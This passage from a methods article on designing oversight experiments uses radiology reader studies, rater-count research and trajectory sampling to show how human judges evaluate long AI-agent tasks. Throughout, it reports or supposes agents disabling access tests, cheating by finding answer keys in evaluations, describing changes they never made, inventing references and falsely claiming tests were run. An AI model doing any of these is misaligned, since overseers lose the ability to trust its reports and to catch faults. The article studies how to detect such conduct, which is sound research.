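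*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar split for categories instead of numerical ratings. Accuracy against the majority vote usually worked best with one or two ratings per item, while measures that compare the full range of opinions usually worked best with dozens or hundreds. In simulations on a dataset of potentially offensive texts, for example, the best number of ratings per item was 2 for accuracy and 140 for a measure of the whole distribution. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) therefore recommend collecting more items to measure agreement with the majority, and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

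One rating per item isn't always best when the metric is accuracy, however. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings instead of fitting distributions. For accuracy, the best number of ratings per item was 1 on one dataset, 40 on another and 100 on a third. One reason is that more ratings make the standard for comparison more reliable. If 60% of people call a conversation unsafe, and a model does so 60% of the time, one human rating matches one model answer 52% of the time. With 100 human ratings and 100 model answers, the majorities match over 90% of the time.

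The 2026 study also tracked who gave each rating, whereas the earlier simulations had treated all ratings as independent. In the toxicity dataset, the same people had rated each batch of 20 comments. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the batches were ignored and 2,500 when they were taken into account, although one rating per comment was still the best choice. Because of this design effect, adding episodes or verdicts cannot make up for having only a few different judges.

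The studies also differ in what they try to find out. People disagree about whether a comment is offensive partly because they have different values, and a researcher may want to measure that disagreement. The maintainers of a billing system can also have different standards, but the question of whether staff can export invoices for other people's customers has a right answer, so disagreement about it is mostly error.

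### What carries over to long episodes

An oversight experiment usually scores each verdict as right or wrong against a reference verdict and averages the scores. That makes it more like the translation study than the toxicity simulations. Extra judges in a condition don't change the reference verdict, so they reduce noise without making the true difference larger. The advice to collect 40 or 100 ratings per item therefore doesn't apply. It would also take too long, because at 2 hours per judgment, a hundred verdicts in each condition would use up the whole 400 hours on a single episode.

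The advice to use single ratings also needs adjusting here. A new sentence to translate or comment to rate takes almost no work to obtain, while an episode can require several hours of an expert's time before anyone judges it in a condition. When it does, the best number of judges per condition is often two or three.

Judges may also disagree more about long work, which is another reason for caution. An eight-hour code change could be wrong in many places, and two reviewers may each find a fault the other missed. Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, found a similar pattern with AI judges that each held their own conversation with a chatbot. Four judges found 3.3 times as many distinct issues as one, but their average score was nearly the same. A team that wants a list of an agent's mistakes therefore has more reason to add judges than a team that only wants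 to measure accuracy.

Reference verdicts also need more judges per episode, because each verdict should be right. Averaging over many episodes reduces random error in the measured accuracy, but it doesn't remove the bias from wrong reference verdicts. Surgical assessment has a similar problem. In *Development of a reliable surgical quality assurance tool for gastrectomy*, a 2024 study, three assessors scored photographs of 62 stomach operations with a reliability of only 0.56. Reaching 0.8 would have taken 13 assessors. The surgical tool needed more assessors, rather than more cases like the intensive-care exam, because each operation had to get its own reliable score instead of contributing to an average.

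Riley and colleagues also found that stability improved greatly, and roughly doubled for English to German, when the same translator rated every system's version of a document. Otherwise, one system might get more of the lenient translators. In oversight experiments, having each judge work in both conditions protects against the same problem.

### A third judge only when two disagree

When two judges disagree, the team can't tell from their verdicts alone who is right. A common solution is to add a third judge and take the majority verdict. If the first two agree, the third can't change the majority, so the team can bring in the third judge only when they disagree. This produces the same majority verdicts as always using three judges, but takes less time.

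Suppose three experts set each reference verdict, each spending 2 hours and each independently right 70% of the time. The third is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens on 42% of episodes, so an average verdict takes 2.42 judgments, or 4.8 hours instead of 6. With one further judgment per episode, as in the unpaired version of the 400-hour example, the budget covers 58 episodes instead of 50. More accurate experts save more time: at 90% accuracy, the first two disagree on 18% of episodes, and the average verdict takes 4.4 hours.

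The rule doesn't catch mistakes that both experts make. If both overlook the disabled test, they agree, and nobody reviews the episode again. A team can estimate how often this happens by having someone spend much longer on a random sample of the episodes on which the first two experts agreed.

The third person can vote without seeing the earlier verdicts, or can read both reviewers' reasons and settle the dispute. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), a third expert reviewed all the expert annotations of creative writing and resolved discrepancies. Reviewing everything is slow for long episodes, but settling a specific dispute may be quick. If one engineer rejected the invoice export because of a disabled test and the other didn't mention it, the third needs only a few minutes to look at that test. However, someone who reads the reasons isn't independent and may side with the more confident reviewer.

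Extra verdicts on disputed episodes can also bias an experiment's results. Suppose a team uses the rule within a condition and then averages the verdicts on each episode. If every judge is right 80% of the time, the measured accuracy will be 83%. When the first two judges disagree, their score is 50%, and a third verdict raises it to 60% on average. But when both are wrong, the team doesn't ask for a third verdict, which might have raised the score. To measure the accuracy of individual judges, the team should use only the first two verdicts.

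A majority vote also measures the accuracy of the panel, which isn't the relevant number if a company will have one engineer review each change. Panels can even do worse than individual reviewers on subtle problems. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing the disabled test, a majority of three will reject the change only 22% of the time, although at least one will notice it 66% of the time. For oversight, it may therefore be better to investigate every rejection than to let two approvals override it.

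### Repeated runs of the same task

An agent's repeated runs of the same task can turn out very differently. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports repeated runs of many agent configurations on four tasks. In 42% of the configuration-task pairs, the agent finished some runs but not others. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, one model's three runs of the same task had very different outcomes, including a score of zero. Scores varied most on complex tasks involving several applications, because an early decision affects everything that follows.

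These differences only partly cancel out over many tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. A score based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. They recommend several runs per task, especially for measuring small improvements.

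In an oversight experiment, repeated runs split the between-episode variance into a part between tasks, ω_T², and a part between runs of the same task, ω_R². With *T* tasks, *R* runs per task and *K* verdicts per condition, the variance of the measured difference is

ω_T²/T + (ω_R² + 2σ²/K)/(TR).

More tasks reduce both terms, so one run per task is the best choice if new tasks take no expert time to create. But someone often has to write the instructions, set up the software and list the requirements. Suppose that this takes 12 expert hours per task, that each run needs 4 hours for reference verdicts and one 2-hour judgment per condition, and that 0.02 of the 0.05 between-episode variance lies between tasks and 0.03 between runs. The 400 hours then cover 20 tasks with one run each, for a minimum detectable effect of 31 points, or 9 tasks with four runs each, for 26 points. With only nine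 tasks, however, the 26-point figure is somewhat optimistic, and one unusual task could change the result considerably.

Repeating runs helps less when most of the variation comes from sources other than chance differences between runs. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested whether AI models can improve the software that connects them to a set of games. Models built this software 27 times and revised each build twice, and the researchers evaluated every version once. Ten evaluations of one unchanged version had a standard deviation of 3.99 points, and the study could detect an average improvement of about 6.5 points or more. If that version was typical, chance differences between evaluations accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in improvement.

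The whole study cost about $18,000. Evaluating every version ten times would have cost about $145,000 and reduced the minimum detectable effect only to about 5.8 points. For the same amount, the researchers could have had models build and revise the software about eight times as often, which would have reduced the minimum detectable effect to about 2.3 points.

Repetition helps more when the tasks are fixed and the systems being compared are similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of AI models on the same questions. Differences between a model's repeated answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over many answers reduced the difference needed for significance from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Wang recommends averaging for such comparisons, but notes that it can't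 reduce the uncertainty from testing only these questions.

The number of runs a team needs also depends on whether it wants to draw conclusions about one task or many. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on single tasks. Detecting the effect of a model upgrade on one task took about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart took between 39 and 113. At 2 hours per judgment, judging 42 runs once in each of two oversight conditions would take 168 hours, and the team would not know how the assistant performs on other tasks.

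A few runs per task can still be useful because they often produce both good and bad episodes from the same instructions. If the agent builds the invoice export correctly in one run and disables the access test in another, the team can check whether judges tell the two runs apart when the task is the same. Different judges should review the two runs, since anyone who found the disabled test in one would look for it in the other.

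## Reader studies in radiology as a model

Radiologists have tested new imaging tools for decades with experiments much like oversight experiments. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists ("readers") interpret scans of the same patients ("cases") with and without a new tool. The analysis estimates how much the tool would help other radiologists with other patients. Readers correspond to judges in an oversight experiment, cases to episodes, and reading with and without the tool to conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on such studies when it evaluates imaging tools before they go on sale.

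### How a reader study works

Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, reanalysed a study of this kind. The study used CT scans of the colon from 107 patients. A separate panel of experienced radiologists set the reference standard by consensus, using colonoscopy reports as well as the scans. The panel found polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, in 60 patients and none in the other 47. Ten other radiologists then read all 107 scans twice, once with software that marks possible polyps and once without. The order was random, and the two readings were two months apart. The researchers compared each radiologist's answers in each condition with the reference standard.

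Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a reader identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the reader clears. A missed polyp counts as a false negative in radiology, but the equivalent mistake in oversight, accepting a bad episode, counts as a false positive.

In many reader studies, readers also give a confidence score, which researchers use to calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy patient, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

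In the polyp study, the radiologists mostly gave confidence scores only where they thought they saw a polyp, so the analysts had to enter zero for every other patient. One reader had just two false alarms, with scores of 40 and 50. When Mallett and colleagues changed both scores to 70, the fitted AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96, although more confident false alarms should count against a reader. They concluded that sensitivity and specificity were more reliable than AUC. These measures are probably also more reliable for agent work if the judge's real decision is whether to accept it.

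### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

An overview of FDA device reviews, *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, explains what it takes to generalise to new readers and new patients. Both groups in the study must be representative, and the analysis must account for variation in both. The standard way to do this is the Obuchowski-Rockette model, which Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, write as

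θ_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij.

They illustrate it with a study by Carolyn Van Dyke, in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on MRI scans of 114 patients, 45 of whom had one. Each radiologist read every patient's scans both as still images and as moving images. The average AUC was 0.941 with still images and 0.897 with moving ones.

- θ_ij is the measured accuracy of reader *j* with method *i*. Van Dyke's study has ten such numbers, one for each reader with each format.
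- μ is the overall average, and τ_i is the effect of the method, which the study is trying to estimate.
- R_j is how much better or worse reader *j* is than the average reader with either method.
- (τR)_ij is how much more or less reader *j* gains from one method than other readers do. Its variance, σ_TR², is half the variance between readers in the true difference between the methods.
- ε_ij is measurement error, with variance σ_ε². It arises because the reader saw only a sample of cases and might read the same scan differently on another day.

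The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. The model therefore has three covariances: Cov1 for the same reader with different methods, Cov2 for different readers with the same method, and Cov3 for different readers with different methods. With *r* readers, the variance of the difference between the two methods is

(2/r)[σ_TR² + σ_ε² − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)].

R_j has dropped out because the same people read with both methods. Cov1 reduces the variance, which is the benefit of pairing. The last term covers luck that all readers share under one method but not the other, for instance if this sample of patients happens to look unusually clear in moving images. Only extra cases can remove that luck. With unlimited cases, the variance falls to 2σ_TR²/r, which only more readers can reduce.

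The older Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method leaves out one case at a time and uses the change in a reader's AUC to calculate a score for that case. It then analyses these scores by imaging method, reader and case. Hillis and Schartz treat it as a special case of the Obuchowski-Rockette model.

Both methods are roundabout because of the AUC. Hillis explains in the abstract of a University of Iowa talk that an ordinary mixed model can't be used because a reader's performance measure has no value for an individual case. In oversight experiments, each verdict on an episode can be scored as right or wrong, so researchers can use a mixed logistic regression with terms for judges and episodes. The regression also needs a term that lets the effect of the condition differ between judges, to account for the equivalent of σ_TR².

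### Treating readers as fixed

Analysts can also treat the readers as fixed and draw conclusions only about the people who took part. This removes σ_TR² from the formula and makes the interval narrower. In Van Dyke's study, the 95% interval for the advantage of still images ran from −0.0004 to 0.088, so it just included zero. If we leave out σ_TR² and keep the other published estimates, the interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.080 and the result becomes significant. That interval is correct for judging whether these five radiologists would do better with still images on new patients, but it is too narrow for a claim about radiologists in general.

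*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) found that this mistake may have affected a well-known result. The CheXNet paper had reported that its AI model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays significantly better than the average of four radiologists. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated each radiologist's results from the published graph and analysed them with a method that allows for differences between readers. The radiologists' AUC was 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.83, which includes the model's 0.77. Reading values off a graph is imprecise, but the interval is so wide that small errors would not change this finding.

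### The limit set by a small number of judges

In an oversight experiment, the equivalent of σ_TR² is the variation between judges in how much the assistant helps them. If this benefit is normally distributed across judges, with a mean and standard deviation of 10 percentage points each, about one judge in six is less accurate with the assistant than without it.

With five judges, this variation contributes a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. The team can't reduce it by collecting more episodes, because it depends on which five people happened to take part.

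In the paired version of the 400-hour example, with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error was 5 points and the minimum detectable effect was 14 points. Adding the variation between five judges raises the standard error to √(5² + 4.5²) = 6.7 points and the minimum detectable effect to about 19 points.

| Judges | Verdicts per judge | Minimum detectable effect with 400 hours | With unlimited episodes |
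|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 19 points | 13 points |
| 10 | 20 | 17 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 10 | 15 points | 6 points |
| 40 | 5 | 15 points | 4 points |

The table assumes the team knows that the standard deviation is 10 points. In practice, the team has to estimate it from the same judges, which is difficult with only five. Allowing for this raises the figure for five judges and unlimited episodes from 13 to about 17 points.

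Recruiting more judges is usually much cheaper than collecting more verdicts. To match the precision of 20 judges, a team with five would need about 250 episodes and 1,000 hours of judging. At the earlier prices, training 15 more judges for two hours each would cost $3,000, while the extra 600 hours of judging would cost $60,000. However, finding 20 qualified people is difficult.

Nobody has measured this standard deviation well for long agent tasks, so 10 points is an assumption. Van Dyke's data imply a much smaller variation, about 0.02 in AUC, but they compare two image formats. The way people work probably changes less between image formats than between working alone and working with an AI assistant.

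*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on AI assistance. Yu and colleagues analysed how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The radiologists gave the probability of each of 15 findings, and Yu and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the reference on a scale of 0 to 100. After adjusting for noise, they found that the half of radiologists who benefited most reduced their error by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half increased theirs by 0.36. Both changes are small compared with unassisted errors of roughly 6 to 14 points. Because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, a study with a few radiologists could easily have found that the AI helped or that it did harm.

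Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. Weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more when the researchers measured unassisted skill and improvement on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases can mislead because someone who does badly on them by chance will usually look better on the next measurement, with or without help. An oversight team therefore probably can't make up for having few judges by choosing people who seem typical.

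### Who reads which cases

In a fully crossed design, every reader reads every case with both methods. Marra (2024), in *G4 & the balanced metric family*, notes that the FDA recommends this design because the data are balanced and the statistical power is higher. In split-plot designs, each reader or each case takes part in only some of the combinations.

The table compares five designs that would have about 80% power to detect an AUC difference of 0.05, based on estimates from Van Dyke's data. The first two rows come from Hillis and Schartz, and the others are approximations calculated from their formulas.

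| Design | Readers | Readings per reader | Total cases | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 8 | 268 | 134 | 2,144 |
| Reader-nested: each reader uses only one method | 20 | 135 | 135 | 2,700 |
| Cases nested within readers: each reader has separate cases and reads them with both methods | 8 | 140 | 570 | 1,140 |
| Mixed split-plot: two groups of four readers, with separate cases for each group | 8 | 190 | 190 | 1,500 |
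| Cases nested within methods: everyone reads every case, but with only one method | 8 | 700 | 700 | 5,600 |

Giving readers separate cases nearly halves the number of readings but requires over four times as many cases, each with a reference standard. The mixed design needs about 40% more cases than the fully crossed design and 30% fewer readings. *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs* (Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis) found in simulations that three existing methods of analysis give valid results for split-plot studies.

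Researchers use the reader-nested design mainly when they have to. In *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI in Women* (2026), four radiologists compared two kinds of mammogram, and four others read the MRI scans. The last design in the table suits tests that a patient can't safely have twice. Oversight experiments rarely have that problem because a recorded episode can be judged in any number of conditions.

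All of these studies would take too many expert hours with long agent tasks. At 2 hours per judgment, each of the eight readers in the fully crossed design would work for 536 hours. With 400 hours in total, five judges could each assess only the same 20 episodes in both conditions. If judges disagree on 20% of episodes and the benefit varies between episodes as assumed in the previous section, the minimum detectable effect would be about 23 points, compared with 19 for the paired design with 100 episodes. However, the fully crossed study needs only 20 reference verdicts, which at 8 hours each would take 160 hours, instead of 800 for the paired design.

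Real studies of slow work also tend to have uneven data, because some judges finish more episodes than others. Wen and Gallas (2023), in *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs*, show how to estimate the variance components from such data when the measurements are numerical. They developed the method partly because some reading tasks take too long for every reader to do every case.

### Planning a study

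Hillis and Schartz recommend the following procedure:

1. Choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Estimate σ_TR², σ_ε² and the covariances from a pilot or a similar earlier study.
3. Scale the error variance and covariances to the planned number of cases. Doubling the cases halves them, but leaves σ_TR² unchanged.
4. For each possible number of readers, find the smallest number of cases that gives 80% power.
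5. If no combination is affordable, change the target difference or the power and repeat the calculation.

The power depends mainly on

λ = (r d²/2) / {σ_TR² + (c*/c)[σ_ε² − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]},

where *d* is the difference to detect, *c** the number of cases in the pilot and *c* the number in the planned study. This is the squared difference divided by its variance. For *d* = 0.05, seven readers and 148 cases, Van Dyke's estimates give λ = 8.4. The difference is therefore √8.4 = 2.9 standard errors, and the power is 80%. The simpler rule of 2.8 standard errors gives almost the same answer, because it leaves out only the uncertainty in the variance estimates.

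| Readers | Cases needed for 80% power | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 2,000 | more than 12,000 |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

Increasing the number of readers from five to eight reduces the number of cases needed by more than a third, while the total number of readings hardly changes. Extra readers are therefore especially useful when establishing the reference standard for each case is expensive. With three readers, the formula implies that even an unlimited number of cases would not give 80% power.

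Hillis and Schartz advise researchers to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if they want to generalise to other readers. With fewer, they recommend treating the readers as fixed and stating that the conclusions apply only to them. Meeting the four-reader minimum doesn't guarantee enough statistical power.

Oversight researchers can follow the same steps, but step 2 is hard without earlier studies. Hillis and Schartz write that even in radiology, researchers rarely publish all their variance estimates. An oversight team that published all its estimates would make the next team's calculation much easier.

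### Seventeen radiologists and 500 mammograms

*Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives the usual size of a reader study as 4 to 10 radiologists, with 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, ran a much larger one in Singapore. Seventeen radiologists (four consultants, four senior residents and nine junior residents) read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists first read the mammograms without AI over six weeks. After a month's break, they read them again in a different order, with an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas and gave risk scores.

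That makes 17,000 readings. A reading took between 50 and 81 seconds on average, depending on the group and the condition, so the readings took about 294 hours in total. At 2 hours per judgment, 17,000 judgments of agent work would take 34,000 hours.

Even this study left the benefit of AI uncertain. With AI, sensitivity rose significantly, from 55% to 64% among senior residents and from 57% to 62% among junior residents. AUC rose by 0.027 for senior residents (95% interval −0.014 to 0.068) and by 0.008 for junior residents (−0.011 to 0.027), but neither gain was significant. Although both groups read the same 500 mammograms, the interval for senior residents is twice as wide, probably because there were only four of them, compared with nine junior residents. Goh and colleagues used the Obuchowski-Rockette method for AUC but a permutation test for sensitivity, so the sensitivity results may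 not fully account for differences between readers.

Everyone read without AI first, so practice could also explain some of the improvement. Junior residents took 70 seconds per mammogram in the first round and 50 in the second, but they had read 500 mammograms in between. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they could have avoided by having half the radiologists start with AI.

### How well the design fits long agent tasks

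Radiologists often add diseased cases to a study, a practice called enrichment. If 1% of women in a screening programme have cancer, a random sample of 500 would contain about five cancer cases, too few to measure sensitivity. Oversight researchers need enrichment too, because agents may disable a safeguard in only a small share of episodes.

But enrichment changes what the results mean. In Singapore, senior residents with AI detected 64% of cancers and cleared 97% of healthy women. With half of the women ill, about 95% of the mammograms they flagged would show cancer. If 1% were ill, only 16% would. Overall accuracy is also misleading when bad cases are rare, because at that 1% rate a reader who cleared everyone would be right 99% of the time. Oversight studies should therefore report accuracy on good and bad episodes separately.

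The time saved also depends on the mix of cases. The Singapore radiologists saved 18 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11 on those with it, so the average saving could be larger in routine screening, where cancer is rarer, than in the study. Judges may also behave differently when half the episodes are bad. Goh and colleagues did not tell readers that the sample was enriched with cancers, but a judge who finds a serious fault in half the code changes will soon suspect enrichment.

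Washout periods are harder to copy. Mallett and colleagues report that reader studies often leave at least a month between readings of the same case. A month is plausibly enough for 500 mammograms read at about a minute each, since few people would remember any one of them, but it is probably too short after someone has spent two hours on one code change. The Singapore study also ran from May to August, and an AI assistant can become out of date in four months.

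Reference standards in radiology can be much better than expert opinion. In the Singapore study, a biopsy confirmed every cancer, and the women counted as cancer-free had either a benign biopsy or two years without a cancer diagnosis. A team could likewise wait to see whether a code change causes problems in use, but that is slow and misses faults that nobody triggers. The team could also plant faults, which would give it certainty about those faults but not about the rest of the work. For most long tasks, the reference standard will be the judgment of a panel of experts with more time or information than the judges, as in the polyp study.

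Reader studies are also somewhat artificial. The FDA overview notes that readers usually see only the images, while doctors in practice may also have the patient's history and other test results. It describes this as acceptable for comparing two ways of reading, but not for measuring how accurate doctors are at work. It also recommends training readers on the tool beforehand so that they aren't learning it during the study. Both points apply to engineers who use a new assistant to review code from an unfamiliar project.

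### A genomics agent tested with this design

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, adapted the design to slower work. They tested ClinGeX, an AI agent that helps specialists interpret genetic findings by searching databases, applying guidelines and running calculations. Their study had three separate parts, each with 15 professionals and 45 cases. Participants worked without AI, with the general-purpose chatbot DeepSeek, or with ClinGeX.

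Each reader completed nine cases over two weeks, three in each condition. Each case went to three different readers, one per condition, so nobody saw a case twice and the study needed no washout period. A panel of three experts, who did not know which condition each answer came from, judged whether the answers were substantially correct.

| Task | Correct without AI | Correct with DeepSeek | Correct with ClinGeX | Median time, without AI and with ClinGeX |
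|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying genetic variants | 22% | 16% | 51% | 60 and 15 minutes |
| Interpreting findings in rare diseases | 29% | 31% | 58% | 30 and 15 minutes |
| Choosing the next step for cancer patients | 31% | 20% | 64% | 15 and 11 minutes |

The improvement over working without AI was significant in all three tasks. Each percentage comes from only 45 answers, but the effects were about 30 points, large enough for a small study to detect. The DeepSeek condition showed that not every AI system produced the same gains. DeepSeek users did worse than unaided participants in two tasks, but by only three and five answers out of 45, which is weak evidence that DeepSeek did harm.

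Zheng and colleagues used a mixed logistic regression that allowed for differences between readers and between cases, but assumed that each condition had the same effect on every reader. This assumption probably matters little here. For variant classification, the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 11 points for the improvement with ClinGeX. If the benefit varied between readers with a standard deviation of 10 points, that variation would contribute a standard error of 2.6 points with 15 readers, and the combined standard error would still be about 11. With five readers and many more cases each, the same assumption could make the confidence interval far too narrow. A more relevant concern is that results for cases from the same patient may be correlated, since the 45 rare-disease cases came from only 25 patients. This could happen even though nobody was assigned two cases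 from the same patient.

The times are less reliable than the accuracy figures. Participants could leave a case and return to it later, so the platform's timestamps included breaks and other work. Zheng and colleagues therefore asked participants at the end to estimate their average time per case in each condition. By then, participants knew which system they had used and might have had a favourite. Judges of long agent tasks will also need breaks, so a timer they can pause would give better data.

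The participants also differed from judges in an oversight experiment because they answered each question themselves, with the agent's help, instead of accepting or rejecting its finished work. They gave better answers with ClinGeX, but the results provide less evidence of how often they noticed its mistakes. Researchers could measure that by giving each specialist a finished report from the agent, with errors in about half of the reports, and asking whether it is fit to use. The same allocation of cases and the short sessions with many different people would still work.

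## Grading the final product, sampled segments or the whole trajectory

In the 400-hour example, engineers have 2 hours for each judgment. They could spend that time on the final product, on sampled segments of the trajectory, or on the whole trajectory. Suppose the agent took 200 steps to build the invoice export, where a step is one action and its result. An engineer who reads every step in 2 hours has 36 seconds for each.

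| What the judge reads | Time | Faults it can reveal | Faults the judge can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final product | 11 minutes on average in the Remote Labor Index, 109 minutes in GDPval | missing features, wrong results, code that fails when run | a skipped check, a fabricated result, a forbidden shortcut |
| 40 random steps of 200 | 24 minutes at 36 seconds per step | faults visible within those steps | faults in the other 160 steps, omissions, contradictions between distant steps |
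| Whole trajectory | 2 hours at 36 seconds per step, far longer for the longest runs | any fault in the agent's recorded actions | faults lost in the volume of text, and anything the record leaves out |

### What a final product can hide

A judge who has the final product can run it and compare it with the request. This is the most direct test of whether the export works, but a weaker test of how the agent did the work. If the agent falsely reports that it tried the export on 10,000 invoices, the code may look the same as it would if the report were true.

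Reviewers can catch some false claims without the trajectory. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,247 code changes by agents. The most common mismatch between description and code was a "phantom change", where the agent described work that was absent from the code. A reviewer can find these by comparing the description with the code.

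Reviewers can also find invented references in a finished paper. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a run in which an agent wrote a machine learning paper on a question human researchers had already studied. They looked up both papers' references in bibliographic databases and could not confirm 18 of the agent's 46, compared with 4 of the humans' 69. A reference missing from the databases may still be real, but reviewers can use the lookup to decide which references to check. Fabricated data are much harder to spot, because a table of invented results can look just like a table of real ones.

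Cheating is a particular problem when graders check only the final answer, because an agent that finds the answer key can submit the same answer as one that solves the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of AI models' hacking abilities. METR (2026) also found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs of long tasks.

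The trajectory helps with such cases but rarely resolves them. Estes and colleagues listed eleven things that code reviewers want to know and rated how well a trajectory shows each. It directly shows which AI model made the change and what instructions the model had, but it gives only partial information about most of the others. For instance, it shows which tests the agent ran after its last edit and whether they were the project's own or written by the agent, but the reviewer still has to decide whether those tests exercised the new code.

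### The whole trajectory

Trajectories can be far too long to read in full. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covered 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. The agent in Pilditch and colleagues' example generated almost 13 million tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading the whole run would take about 650 hours, well over the budget of the 400-hour example. A judge who read only the main agent's output would miss the 89% of the text written by sub-agents, to which the main agent had delegated work.

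Even a short trajectory can mislead, because it mixes records of what happened with the agent's own account of it. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. In another task, the agent could not find an aquarium's youth ticket price and used an estimate. Six participants encountered this, and only three noticed. In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

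A judge who sees the trajectory should therefore also be able to open the final product, and should trust tool results more than the agent's commentary. A better display can help people find information, as AgentGUI did in Zhao and colleagues' test, but a judge also has to know what to look for.

### Thirty-six people and 71 silent defects

An October 2026 experiment shows most clearly how important it is to know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each use a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks that came with the task in two others, and had a silent defect in the last two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.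 The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, but their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

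Almost everyone did some checking of their own, so laziness is not a good explanation. The 43 failures break down as follows:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the checks provided | 6 |
| Made generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
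| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate a member's balance but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants produced revealing evidence in 35 of the 71 cases (49%) and recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 (86%). In most of the failed cases, therefore, participants never produced the evidence they needed. A judge who reads steps selected by someone else would probably recognise the defect less than 86% of the time, because these participants had usually designed the revealing test themselves and knew what result to expect.

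Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference is time spent repairing code, so this is weak evidence that slower reviewing would catch more defects.

The share of participants who fixed the defect also varied by task, from 8% to 75%, so the results of a study with few episodes depend heavily on which faults those episodes contain. Recent failures may also make judges more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because the second group had only six people. Randomising the order of good and bad episodes for each judge is a simple precaution.

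The functions were short and the researchers had planted the defects. A reviewer of an eight-hour code change has many more requirements to think of and would probably choose the right test less often.

### The chance that a sample includes the fault

A judge who reads a sample of the trajectory can catch a fault only if the sample includes it. Suppose that the fault occupies *f* of *N* steps and the judge reads *n* steps chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one faulty step is

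1 − C(N − f, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose *n* steps from *N*. If a fault occupies 4 of 200 steps and the judge reads 40, the chance that all four fall outside the sample is

(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) = 0.41.

The sample therefore includes part of the fault about 59% of the time. It includes a one-step fault, such as the edit that disabled the access test, only 20% of the time.

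The judge also has to recognise the fault. If judges recognise 60% of the faults they are shown, they catch the four-step fault 0.59 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and the one-step fault 12% of the time.

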